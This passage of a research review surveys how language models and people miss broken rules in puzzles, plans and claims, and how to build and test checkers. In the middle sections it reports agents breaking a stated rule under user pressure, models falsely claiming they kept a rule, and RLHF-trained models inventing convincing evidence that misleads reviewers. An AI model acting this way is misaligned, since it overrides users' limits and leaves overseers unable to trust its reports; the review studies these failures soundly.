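The version with working contained only rule-breaking assignments, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%. The bare-verdict test included some valid assignments, and ten of the twelve models did no better than chance on it when valid and invalid assignments counted equally. Ministral-3B rejected 99.7% of the rule-breaking assignments but also nearly all of the valid ones.

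There is some evidence that models have a real ability to check rules. When asked about individual clauses, eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, again with both kinds of case counting equally. However, a model can be good at judging single clauses and still reject almost every valid assignment. If it judges each clause correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will wrongly find at least one violation in 78% of valid assignments with 50 clauses.

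Another problem is that the tests allow different amounts of working. A model that needs several hundred tokens to find a broken clause could not have found it while following an instruction to write only the answer. Comparing the main test with the bare verdicts would be fairer, but those verdicts were mostly guesses. Gemma-4-31B comes closest to a clear case. Its bare verdicts were right 68% of the time on the balanced measure, yet it repeated 96.6% of the assignments it had rejected in those verdicts.

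The prompt also required a complete assignment, so the models had no way to object without supplying one. Some could rarely find a valid assignment. Ministral-3B, the weakest solver, found one for 2.6% of the formulas without help. A model might therefore detect that an assignment is wrong and still repeat it because it can't find a better one.

Two of the same models behaved quite differently on another puzzle with explicit rules. Kawada and Kellis gave the models family trees and asked for each person's genotype, which had to fit the person's visible traits and the parents' genotypes. Gemma-4-31B repeated only 17.7% of the rule-breaking answers and Llama-3.3-70B repeated 20.3%, but Llama-3.1-8B still repeated 97.8%. After rejecting an answer in the separate check, Gemma gave a valid solution of its own 80% of the time.

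Gemma found a valid set of genotypes for only 16.3% of the family trees without help, so a low success rate does not always lead to copying. The supplied answer may even have helped, because each inheritance rule concerns only one child and two parents, and a model may be able to correct the wrong person and keep the rest. In a 3-SAT formula, changing one variable can break clauses anywhere in the list. The 93% to 100% figure comes from 3-SAT with immediate answers and does not apply to every rule-based puzzle.

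If a model's verdicts guided its answers, it should repeat wrong answers it had rejected much less often than wrong answers in general. On the family trees, Llama-3.1-70B repeated 42.3% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 46.6% of all wrong answers. The gap was under five percentage points for every model on these trees and on two kinds of quantum physics problem. This fits the claim that verdicts have little influence, but the comparison is weak for a model that rejects almost everything, because the two groups of answers are nearly the same.

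### What longer working changed

All the models in these experiments ran with their thinking mode disabled, but in some physics and biology problems they could write out their working before they answered. Most did not, with ten of the twelve models using a median of 33 tokens or fewer out of a possible 4,096.

Gemma-4-31B did use the chance to work through a problem before answering, and it became much less likely to accept a wrong answer. In one set of problems, the model had to calculate the current in every branch of an electrical circuit. When it had to answer immediately, it repeated 93% of the wrong answers it was given. When it could write out its working, it repeated 45% in the third of its replies with the least working and 21% in the third with the most. The longer replies may have been about different circuits, so length may not explain the gap between 45% and 21%. The fall from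 93% is stronger evidence that working helps, because it compares two instructions for the same kind of problem.

Gemma solved 82% of these circuits by itself, so it could often replace the wrong currents with the right ones. It did this 317 times, which means longer working removed many of the errors. It repeated the wrong answer 196 times. In 54 of those replies, its working contained every correct value, but the final answer still gave the wrong ones.

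### Inside the model

Kawada and Kellis used arithmetic to look for where a check fails to affect an answer. The last digit of a sum or product is easy to verify without doing the whole calculation. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so 138 cannot be right. The answer 137 passes this test, but the correct result is 127.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell whether a supplied number had the right last digit. It was correct 84% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 75% for a small Gemma model. They then strengthened or weakened the signal the classifier had picked up. Gemma's rate of accepting the supplied number rose from 37% to 53% over the range, while Llama's hardly moved, even though its internal activity carried the relevant information. The signal might be a by-product of some other computation, and this comparison covers only two models.

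In a related test, the researchers altered Llama's internal state so that it stopped repeating the supplied number. When they asked for a verdict before the model answered, it still called the number correct in 58 of 60 cases, but when they asked afterwards, it called the number incorrect in all 60. The model apparently based the later verdict on the answer it had just given. Something similar may explain why the models in DriftBench marked constraints as met when their proposals no longer met them.

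### Reviewing a chain of reasoning

*RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reasoning model can find the error in a worked solution. It has 1,737 puzzles from mock exams for Indian government jobs. Most concern the order of people or objects, and a quarter are seating arrangements. The seating puzzles were hard for every model tested; gpt-oss-120b scored 52.0% on them and OpenAI's o3 scored 25.9%. Models often placed the first few people correctly, then broke an early rule when placing a later person.

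The reviewer was QwQ-32B, a 2025 reasoning model, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It reviewed DeepSeek-R1 solutions that had led to wrong answers, and then its own failed solutions.

| Task for QwQ-32B | Right | Wrong | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between a correct and an incorrect answer | 32.4% | 12.6% | 55.0% |
| Judge DeepSeek-R1's flawed reasoning | 44.1% | 45.2% | 10.6% |
| Judge again the flawed reasoning it had accepted | 4.4% | 44.3% | 51.3% |
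| Judge its own flawed reasoning | 17.3% | 67.7% | 14.9% |

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 misread a rule about relative position and concluded that a person called Anu was third to the left. QwQ described the reasoning as a logical, step-by-step deduction and accepted it without solving the puzzle again.

All the reasoning in this test was flawed, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%. That makes a coin toss the wrong baseline for the 44.1%, which Halder and colleagues call no better than chance. The test also doesn't measure how often QwQ would wrongly reject sound reasoning. Choosing between two answers is a better measure of judgment because one of them is always right. QwQ chose correctly in 72% of the cases it finished, but it ran out of tokens in more than half of the cases, so a higher limit might change the result considerably.

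The model's low score on its own reasoning also has two possible explanations. Halder and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. But the score may also be low because errors are harder to find in a puzzle one can't solve. The model had failed every puzzle in that set, whereas it could probably solve some of the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 had failed. To separate the two explanations, both models would have to review the same flawed solutions.

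The arithmetic experiment by Kawada and Kellis avoids this problem. They sampled each model's answers 48 times to find its most common mistake on a calculation. They then gave the model a new prompt containing either that mistake or another wrong number about as far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own usual mistake 65.4% of the time and the other wrong numbers 6.4% of the time. All nine models were more likely to accept their own usual mistake, although the difference was small for those that accepted almost anything.

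A second copy of a model is therefore a poor reviewer of the first, even when it isn't told who wrote the answer. If both copies tend to read "immediately left of" as "left of", the reviewer will pass answers that contain this mistake. Models showed the same weakness when they wrote solver code that repeated the errors in their own reasoning.

### Judges that check the prominent part

A judge can also miss a violation because the most noticeable part of an answer is right. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Verification Fails*, using scientific claims rather than puzzles. Models had to decide whether evidence from clinical trials, tables or charts supported every part of a claim.

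In existing tests, a false claim usually has one conspicuous error, such as a changed number or a reversed trend. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to generate false claims in which the prominent part is true and the error lies elsewhere. For example, a claim might correctly report that a treatment lowered blood pressure but misstate how the effect differed between two groups of patients. Finding the error often requires combining two or more facts. People removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, leaving about 200 for each type of evidence.

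The results for charts show the largest drops:

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims with a true prominent part rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| o4-mini | 78.9% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

All eight commercial models rejected fewer of the new claims than of the ordinary false ones, for all three types of evidence. The drop ranged from 2.0 percentage points for GPT-5.4 on tables to 26.7 for Gemini 3 Flash on charts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look best in the right-hand column, but they also rejected nearly half of the true claims about charts.

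Liu and colleagues conclude that models by default check the most prominent constraint and accept the claim if that constraint holds. Their follow-up experiments suggest that skipping the other constraints is only part of the problem, because a model that looks at the right part of a claim may still be unable to work out whether it is true. Giving the models the individual facts they needed did not consistently help, but explaining how the facts fit together did. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to split each claim into parts and check every one, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones.

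Puzzles differ because they usually list their rules, so the judge does not have to discover what to check. But checking some rules, such as a limit on each nurse's weekly hours, requires the judge to combine many parts of an answer. An answer's explanation can also make some rules more prominent than others. The statements accompanying the faulty five-seat plan leave out the broken rule, so a judge that verified only those statements would accept the plan.

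### Missed violations and false alarms

Outside puzzles, model judges detected violations well in *SEQUOR*, but a judge in *PROBE* flagged far too many. These tests concern instructions and policies, so neither gives an error rate for timetables or seating plans.

When a separate program discards every answer that a judge rejects, the model no longer has to act on its own verdict. This avoids the gap that Kawada and Kellis found, but the outcome depends on how often the judge accepts infeasible plans and how often it rejects feasible ones. Suppose 60 of 100 plans are feasible, and the judge rejects 90% of the infeasible ones. If it also rejects 30% of the feasible plans, 46 plans remain and 42 of them, or 91%, are feasible. If it instead rejects 90% of the feasible plans, ten remain and six are feasible, the same 60% as before filtering.

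## Why do people miss broken rules in a well-written answer?

Finding a broken rule usually takes much more effort than reading the answer, and a well-written answer gives people little reason to make that effort. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), reviewers accepted 41.0% of a model's wrong answers before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and 65.1% afterwards, although they spent just as long on them.

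The experiments on people described here used mazes, trivia, reading questions, programs and everyday errands. None used timetables or seating plans, so part of the explanation for why people miss broken rules in puzzles is inference.

### Does the answer admit the breach?

When a model breaks a rule, its answer may admit this, leave it unmentioned or claim that the rule was kept. Vasileva's writing test, which bans a particular letter, shows how much models differ. The 15 models broke this rule 5,267 times, sometimes in the text itself and sometimes only in an explanation of why the model had declined the task.

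| Model | Failures | Openly declined | Used the letter in the text itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 443 (90%) | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 397 (92%) | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 50 (86%) | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 56 (27%) | 144 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 28 (19%) | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 3 (0.5%) | 566 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 511 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 0 | 76 |

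In most of the failures missing from the last two columns, the model used the letter while restating the rule.

The right-hand column matters more to a reader than the share of open refusals, because a refusal at least gives a warning. Flash-Lite never refused, but it failed far less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and so produced about half as many faulty texts.

Open refusals are also unusually common for this rule. Across all 36 rule types, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable tasks they failed. GPT-5.5 refused only 17% of them, so readers got no such warning for most of its failures. The Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Flash-Lite refused less than 1%.

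These counts do not separate answers that leave the broken rule unmentioned from answers that falsely claim success. Vasileva's audit of an earlier version of the test did find such claims. Some models avoided the letter in the answer itself, then added a note such as "I wrote this without using the letter 'j' anywhere", which contains the letter. Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the rule in that version. In the final version, 92% of the same model's failures count as refusals, so the distinction between the categories may not be entirely reliable.

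False claims were much more common in the closing checklists of DriftBench, the test with research proposals.

### Exceptions under pressure

Models sometimes recognise a rule and break it anyway. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied this with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task step by step. One travel task requires the agent to get someone to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, but the fastest train arrives five hours late. When the request was not urgent, the agent correctly replied that no permitted route existed. When the user stressed the urgency, it wrote in its working that it would book a flight "as an exception".

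Jiang and Tang ran 1,000 tasks, including travel planning, web browsing and medical advice, under low and high pressure. The share of rule checks passed fell from 71.1% under low pressure to 54.5% under high pressure for GPT-4o, and from 69.2% to 46.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now old. But GPT-4o reached its goal more often under high pressure (69.0% against 60.9%), on a measure that includes goals reached by breaking a rule.

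GPT-4o also rated the agents' written reasoning on a scale from 0, for a firm refusal, to 5, for an argument that the goal justifies breaking the rule. Its own reasoning averaged 4.6, and that of the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 1.6. Jiang and Tang conclude that better reasoning helps models to justify violations. Five models are too few to establish this, and a low score is not always a good sign, because a model that forgets the rule gets a 2. When GPT-4o had to criticise its own plan before acting, its score rose to 4.8 and it passed slightly fewer checks.

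These ratings cover the agent's working and do not show what it told the traveller. If the final message explains the exception, the traveller can object before the trip. If it contains only the itinerary, the traveller cannot tell from it that the flight is an exception.

A preliminary test suggests that broken rules may be hard to spot from the itinerary alone. When tasks ran to more than 50 steps or the tools became unreliable, the agents' compliance with the traveller's explicit requests fell more than their compliance with common-sense rules. A plan could therefore have sensible connections and hotels but still ignore one of the traveller's requests.

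### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook certain errors, this training may favour answers that contain them.

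Wen and colleagues tested this with two small, 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The reviewers earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

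| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate. The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. In the top row, the reviewers ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

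Carelessness does not explain the increase either. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which reviewers noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing, so reviewers had fewer warning signs. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

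The programming results are closer to puzzles, because a program has to pass every test just as a plan has to keep every rule. Each task came with an average of 34 tests, but in a pilot the reviewers wrote only 2.4 simple ones per program. After training, incorrect programs often passed all of the reviewers' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the reviewer accepted only the trained model's program. Someone who checks three easy rules of a timetable and assumes it keeps the rest makes the same mistake.

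This result is partly due to the experiment's design, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate what reviewers do. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The problem therefore comes from rewarding what reviewers approve of, and it need not affect models trained with reliable checks.

### Longer explanations

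An explanation can also raise people's confidence just by being longer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions, from academic subjects or trivia, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o.

In the experiment on length, 179 of the participants saw one of three kinds of explanation with each answer. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The third kind was only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers also varied how certain the model sounded, balancing this across the three lengths.

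People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with a bare statement, and most confident in those with long explanations. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by how often a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

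The longer explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so the extra confidence may come from either. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the academic questions, and those with trivia questions were told not to look up the answers. By contrast, someone with a seating plan and a list of rules has everything needed to check the plan, so the result applies best to people who read a plan without checking it.

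### What checking costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest of these experiments to puzzle checking. In five studies, a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI system. In most of the studies, the suggestion was wrong for one maze in five. The system's path to a wrong exit always went through a wall, which broke a rule of the maze.

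Some people saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right, up"). The researchers measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

| Change | Maze size | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Larger maze, exit only | 25 × 25 instead of 10 × 10 | More |
| Highlighted path instead of exit only | 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 | No clear change |
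| Highlighted path instead of exit only | 50 × 50 | Fewer |
| Written path instead of exit only | All sizes | No clear change |
| Highlighted path instead of written path | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Fewer |
| Bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01 per correct maze | 50 × 50 | Fewer |

The published estimates appear to be log-odds. If so, the highlighted path reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the largest mazes by a factor of about six, and the larger bonus by a factor of about 2.5.

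The written path gives the same moves as the highlighted one, but readers have to trace them on the maze to see where they cross a wall. Few people seem to have done this successfully, since the written path was no more useful than having no path. It also did not make people noticeably more trusting, so an explanation does not always increase reliance on the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. The results for maze size and path format do not prove this, since some people may have tried to check and failed. The bonus results are better evidence, because an extra 49 cents does not make a maze easier. If people accept fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer pays more, at least some of them must have been making less effort when it paid less.

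In a final study, 76 people could choose between more credits and an easier version of the task. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one, so people value help that makes checking easier.

These mazes were a low-stakes game, and the paths always showed the error. A language model's explanation may leave the error out, as the explanation for the faulty five-seat plan did.

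### When every line looks right

A violation often lies in the relation between two parts of an answer that are both fine on their own. Suppose nurses must have at least 11 hours of rest between shifts, and a roster includes these lines:

- Tuesday: Omar 07:00–15:00, Priya 15:00–23:00
- Wednesday: Priya 07:00–15:00, Omar 15:00–23:00

Each line covers the whole day, and nobody works twice on the same day. But Priya finishes at 23:00 on Tuesday and starts again eight hours later. To notice the problem, a reader has to remember the rule about rest, connect the two lines and work out the hours between the shifts. If the answer describes each day in its own paragraph, the two shifts may be far apart in the text.

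People can understand a roster without checking it against the rules. They tend to notice a misspelt name or a sentence that contradicts itself, but they can read past a broken rule when every sentence makes sense. This would explain why a fluent plan can seem correct to someone who has read all of it.

The experiments support only parts of this explanation. They show that people accept more wrong answers when checking is harder, and that more consistent arguments can make wrong answers more convincing. The claim that a violation is harder to notice when it depends on two distant lines is an inference. The written maze path comes closest to testing it, because whether a move such as "up" is wrong depends on the square it starts from. But a written path also takes longer to follow than a highlighted one, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of having to connect two pieces of information.

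A direct test would show people the same roster with Priya's two shifts side by side or several paragraphs apart, and count how many notice the problem.

Some violations occur in one place and need a different explanation. When models used the forbidden letter in Vasileva's test, 70.6% of the violations were in the first fifth of the text. Readers might still miss them, perhaps because people normally read for meaning rather than individual letters, but Vasileva did not test this on readers.

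### Do checking aids help?

Involving people in a plan does not by itself teach them when to trust it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage.

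Taking part helped people repair poor plans and fix errors, which improved the results, but their trust still did not match whether the outcome was correct. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans may have misled them. Taking part also required more mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and sometimes made the plans worse.

An honest statement of uncertainty can help more. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted an answer less when its wording expressed uncertainty. The researchers then selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the academic questions did not become more accurate, though, probably because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer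 with a better one. A person who doubts a roster, by contrast, can check it against the rules.

Changing how an answer looks can make that check easier. The highlighted path didn't point out any errors, but it helped in the largest mazes by showing the moves where people could compare them with the walls. For a roster, a chart with one row per nurse might help in the same way by putting Priya's two shifts next to each other, though none of these studies tested such a chart.

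In a small exploratory study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the strongest aid marked the error itself by changing the path's colour after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version were each given three wrong suggestions and accepted none. With only 45 decisions, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 6%, or higher if some people are much more trusting than others. When the path stopped at the wall, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than with no path, but not clearly fewer than with an ordinary highlighted path.

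The system can change the colour at the right point only if it has detected where the path crosses the wall. A similar aid for a roster would need a program that had already found the violation.

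## How should an answer be checked against the rules?

The safest way to check an answer is to ignore its explanation and test the solution against each rule separately. A short program does this best, but the program can also be wrong. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, ran their checkers on 450 simple computer tasks and traced 76 wrong verdicts to faults in the checkers. Anyone who measures how often a model breaks rules therefore has to test the checker too.

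### A checker for the five-seat puzzle

1. List every rule, including those that nobody wrote down, such as one person per seat.
2. Read the answer into a fixed format, here a list of names from left to right.
3. Reject the answer if a name is missing, repeated or invented.
4. Test each rule separately.
5. Recalculate any total that the model reports.
6. Return the broken rules by name.

In pseudocode:

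```
people = [Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan, Eva]

check(order):
    if order is not a list of names: return "unreadable"

    faults = []
    for name in order:
        if name not in people:     add "unknown name: " + name
    for person in people:
        if person not in order:    add "missing: " + person
        if person appears twice or more: add "repeated: " + person
    if faults is not empty: return faults

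    A, B, C, D, E = seat numbers of Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan, Eva
    if A == 1 or A == 5:    add "rule 1: Ana is at an end"
    if C != B + 1:          add "rule 2: Ben is not immediately left of Chloe"
    if abs(D - E) == 1:     add "rule 3: Dan is next to Eva"
    if E > A:               add "rule 4: Eva is not left of Ana"
    if abs(A - B) != 1:     add "rule 5: Ana is not next to Ben"
    return faults           (an empty list means the order is feasible)
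```

The faulty plan, "Eva, Ben, Chloe, Ana, Dan", gives A = 4, B = 2, C = 3, D = 5 and E = 1. It passes the first four tests but fails the fifth because A and B differ by 2, so the checker returns "rule 5: Ana is not next to Ben". The true sentences about the other four rules don't affect the result, because the checker never reads them.

A checker has to confirm that every name is present before testing the rules, because an answer can avoid a violation by leaving something out. If Eva has no seat, she can't break a rule against sitting next to Dan or to the right of Ana. For the same reason, Qi and colleagues count a visit without a readable start time as a violation in the travel test *TREK*.

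A list of names also enforces the rule of one person per seat, since each position holds one name. If the model gave seat numbers instead ("Ana 2, Dan 2"), the checker would need a separate test for shared seats.

Unwritten conventions are easy to overlook in the first step. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a test with 3,600 trip, meeting and calendar problems, counts a flight day as a day in both cities, so the stays on one 14-day trip add up to 16 days. A checker that counted each day once would reject the correct itinerary.

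The fifth step matters when a rule limits a total. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested models on 1,000 planning problems written in Bangla. For one problem with no solution, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced a plan that cost one taka more than the budget of 61,799 taka, but gave the total as 60,300. A checker that compared the model's stated total with the budget would have passed this plan.

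### Comparison with a stored answer

Many tests compare the answer with a stored one instead of checking it against the rules. This is quick, and it works if only one answer is right. In *NATURAL PLAN*, a program extracts the days, times and places from the model's plan and gives credit only if all of them match the stored answer. Zheng and colleagues say they added enough constraints to the trip and calendar problems to leave a single solution.

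One example in the paper has at least six correct answers. Harold and Patrick need to meet for half an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Harold is free all day. Patrick is free from 9:30 to 10:30, and for half an hour from 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30. The request is only for a time that works, but the stored answer is 9:30, so a model that suggests 14:30 gets no credit even though it keeps every rule.

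According to *Roles with Rails* (2026), a trip scores zero for one mismatch in the order of cities or the length of a stay, whereas the scorer for meetings counts how many meetings are valid. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trips but replaces exact matching with a program that measures the share of rules an itinerary keeps. *DisasterBench*, a planning test from May 2026, still requires every step to match.

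How much this distorts the results depends on the model. Masud and colleagues also compare each plan with one stored answer, but their prompts explain how to choose between equally good plans. They examined some of the mismatches by hand. Of 50 mismatched plans from the small model Qwen3.5-2B, 49 broke a hard rule. GPT-6.1 Sol produced only six mismatched plans for solvable problems, of which two broke a rule, three chose wrongly between equally good plans, and one was feasible but cost 35 taka more than necessary. Exact matching is therefore a fair measure of broken rules for a weak model, but most of a strong model's mismatches may be feasible plans.

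At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol broke a rule in three of its 1,000 answers, counting the plan that went one taka over budget. GPT-5.2-pro failed on far more of the problems in *ConstraintBench*, 35%, but the two sets of problems differ too much for a direct comparison.

Another approach is to compare totals. *MAPLE* (2026) counts an answer as right if its objective value is within a small tolerance of the reference value, so other optimal plans pass too. But a matching total does not show that the plan keeps the hard rules. Suppose breaking rule 5 only adds a one-point penalty. The order "Dan, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Eva" has no penalty, like the best order, but it breaks rule 4. Testing the rules themselves accepts other valid plans and rejects plans that break a rule. VAL does this for planning tasks, and Pati and colleagues did it by running a solver again on each proposed solution.

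### From free text to a table

A program that checks answers to a seating puzzle needs seat numbers, but models usually answer in prose. In TravelPlanner, GPT-4-Turbo converts each itinerary into a fixed format before a program checks it. Qi and colleagues point out that the scores therefore depend partly on this conversion.

A converter can repair a wrong answer before it is checked. Suppose a model writes "Dan, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan", which leaves out Eva. A converter built to output five different guests may change the first Dan to Eva, and the checker then passes an order that the model never gave. A converter can also make a correct answer wrong, for example by reading a right-to-left list from left to right.

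In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured translation errors in a system that uses language models to translate both rules and plans for a formal checker. They found three omissions or mistakes in three plans with 55 steps in total. One translated dicing tomatoes as mixing, so the checker would not have applied a rule about chopping to that step.

The translated rules contained more errors. A rule that the cook must get a snack while cooking became a rule that someone must provide a snack at some point, which a snack after dinner would satisfy. The translators were GPT-4 and a small Llama model, so newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. The system also translates each formal rule back into everyday language and shows the result to the user for confirmation. This should expose many errors, but a model could restore the missing words when translating back and so hide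 the mistake.

It is safer to ask for answers in a fixed format and read them with an ordinary program, but some answers will be unreadable. Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to follow the required format on 70.3% of the *BANGLAPLAN* problems. The program can also be too strict. The one in *NATURAL PLAN* looks for phrases such as "from Helsinki to Barcelona", so it may miss a correct trip described in different words.

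### Faults in the checker or the puzzle

A checker can leave out a rule, misstate one or enforce one that nobody gave. The puzzle may also be impossible, as in Apple's river-crossing test. Qi and colleagues guard against some of these faults by storing a reference answer for every trip. The answer is a full plan or, if the trip is impossible, a refusal with the right reason. The checker that scores the models gives every reference answer full marks. Fifteen people also rated whether a traveller could really follow the plans, and the researchers revised those that the raters scored low or disagreed on.

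A reference plan shows that the puzzle has a solution and can expose a checker that is too strict. If *TREK* enforced the full minimum length of every visit, its reference plans would fail on 26% of their timed visits, so its checker caps the required minimum at 60 minutes. The cap removed the conflict, but it doesn't show that the checker was at fault. The instructions tell models to match each visit to the attraction's stated duration, so the visits in the reference plans may have been too short.

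A checker that is too loose will still pass the reference plan. If the five-seat checker lacked rule 5, it would pass both the correct order and the faulty one. An earlier version of *TREK* had this kind of fault. It required more travel time for 300 km than for some longer distances, so a schedule could pass by leaving the same gap between all events.

A reference plan also does not show that a model could have known what the checker required. One *TREK* test checks whether the bookings suit the type of traveller, using lists of facilities that the models are not given. For instance, a hotel for a couple needs at least one facility from a list that includes bathtubs, scenic villas and spa access. GPT-5.6 failed this test on 53.7% of the trips it applied to, but failed no other test on more than 13.3%.

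Qi and colleagues attribute any score below 100% to the model and the software it runs in. I think this goes too far, since many couples would be happy with a hotel that has none of those things. GPT-5.6's 46.2% success rate on possible trips is therefore a poor measure of how often it keeps stated rules. The model failed 12.8% of the time on the test for requested hotels, attractions, cars and flights, which also requires a complete itinerary.

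### Testing the checker

To find out whether a checker is too loose, one can give it valid answers with one deliberate violation and see whether it names the right rule. These tests would suit the five-seat checker:

| Order | Expected result | Mistake that the test would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Eva, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan | No faults | A rule that is too strict |
| Eva, Ben, Chloe, Dan, Ana | Rules 1 and 5 | Rule 1 is missing |
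| Eva, Ana, Ben, Dan, Chloe | Rule 2 | "Immediately left" became "somewhere left" |
| Eva, Chloe, Ben, Ana, Dan | Rule 2 | Left and right are swapped |
| Dan, Eva, Ana, Ben, Chloe | Rule 3 | Rule 3 is missing |
| Dan, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Eva | Rule 4 | Rule 4 is missing |
| Eva, Ben, Chloe, Ana, Dan | Rule 5 | Rule 5 is missing |
| Eva, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Chloe | Dan missing, Chloe repeated | The checker does not compare names |

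Rule 2 needs two tests because there are two easy ways to get it wrong, and each test catches only one of them.

Any order that breaks rule 1 also breaks another rule. If Ana is in seat 1, Eva cannot be to her left. If Ana is in seat 5, Ben has to be in seat 4, which leaves no seat for Chloe on his right. A checker without rule 1 would therefore still accept only the correct order, but its list of broken rules would sometimes be incomplete.

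With a puzzle this small, one can also run the checker on all 120 orders and confirm that exactly one passes. If the checker tested for "somewhere left" instead of "immediately left", four would pass.

Someone who misreads a rule may write the same mistake into both the checker and its tests, so a second person should write the tests from the original wording. Masud and colleagues used a similar safeguard for their stored answers. A second person, and then Claude Opus 5.5, solved each problem without seeing the stored answer. People investigated every mismatch, which also helped them find ambiguous prompts.

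Wei and colleagues wrote checkers for 33 desktop programs, including browsers and office software, and tested the checkers on both correct and incorrect cases. Faults remained, so they compared the checkers with a model judge on the 450 tasks. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The checker was at fault in 76 of these, and their automatic repair process fixed 68. On 120 tasks that people had also judged, the checkers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%, while the model judge agreed with people on 95 (79%). This method misses any mistake that the checker and the judge share, because it finds faults only where they disagree.

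### What to report

A single score can hide very different behaviour. This table shows what five set-ups did with the 744 solvable problems in *BANGLAPLAN* and how many of the 256 impossible ones they recognised.

| Model | Correct plan | Wrong plan | Called impossible | Unreadable | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
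| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 82.7% | 14.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking | 76.9% | 14.5% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no thinking | 19.5% | 39.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3% | 17.5% | 1.9% | 70.3% | 3.1% |

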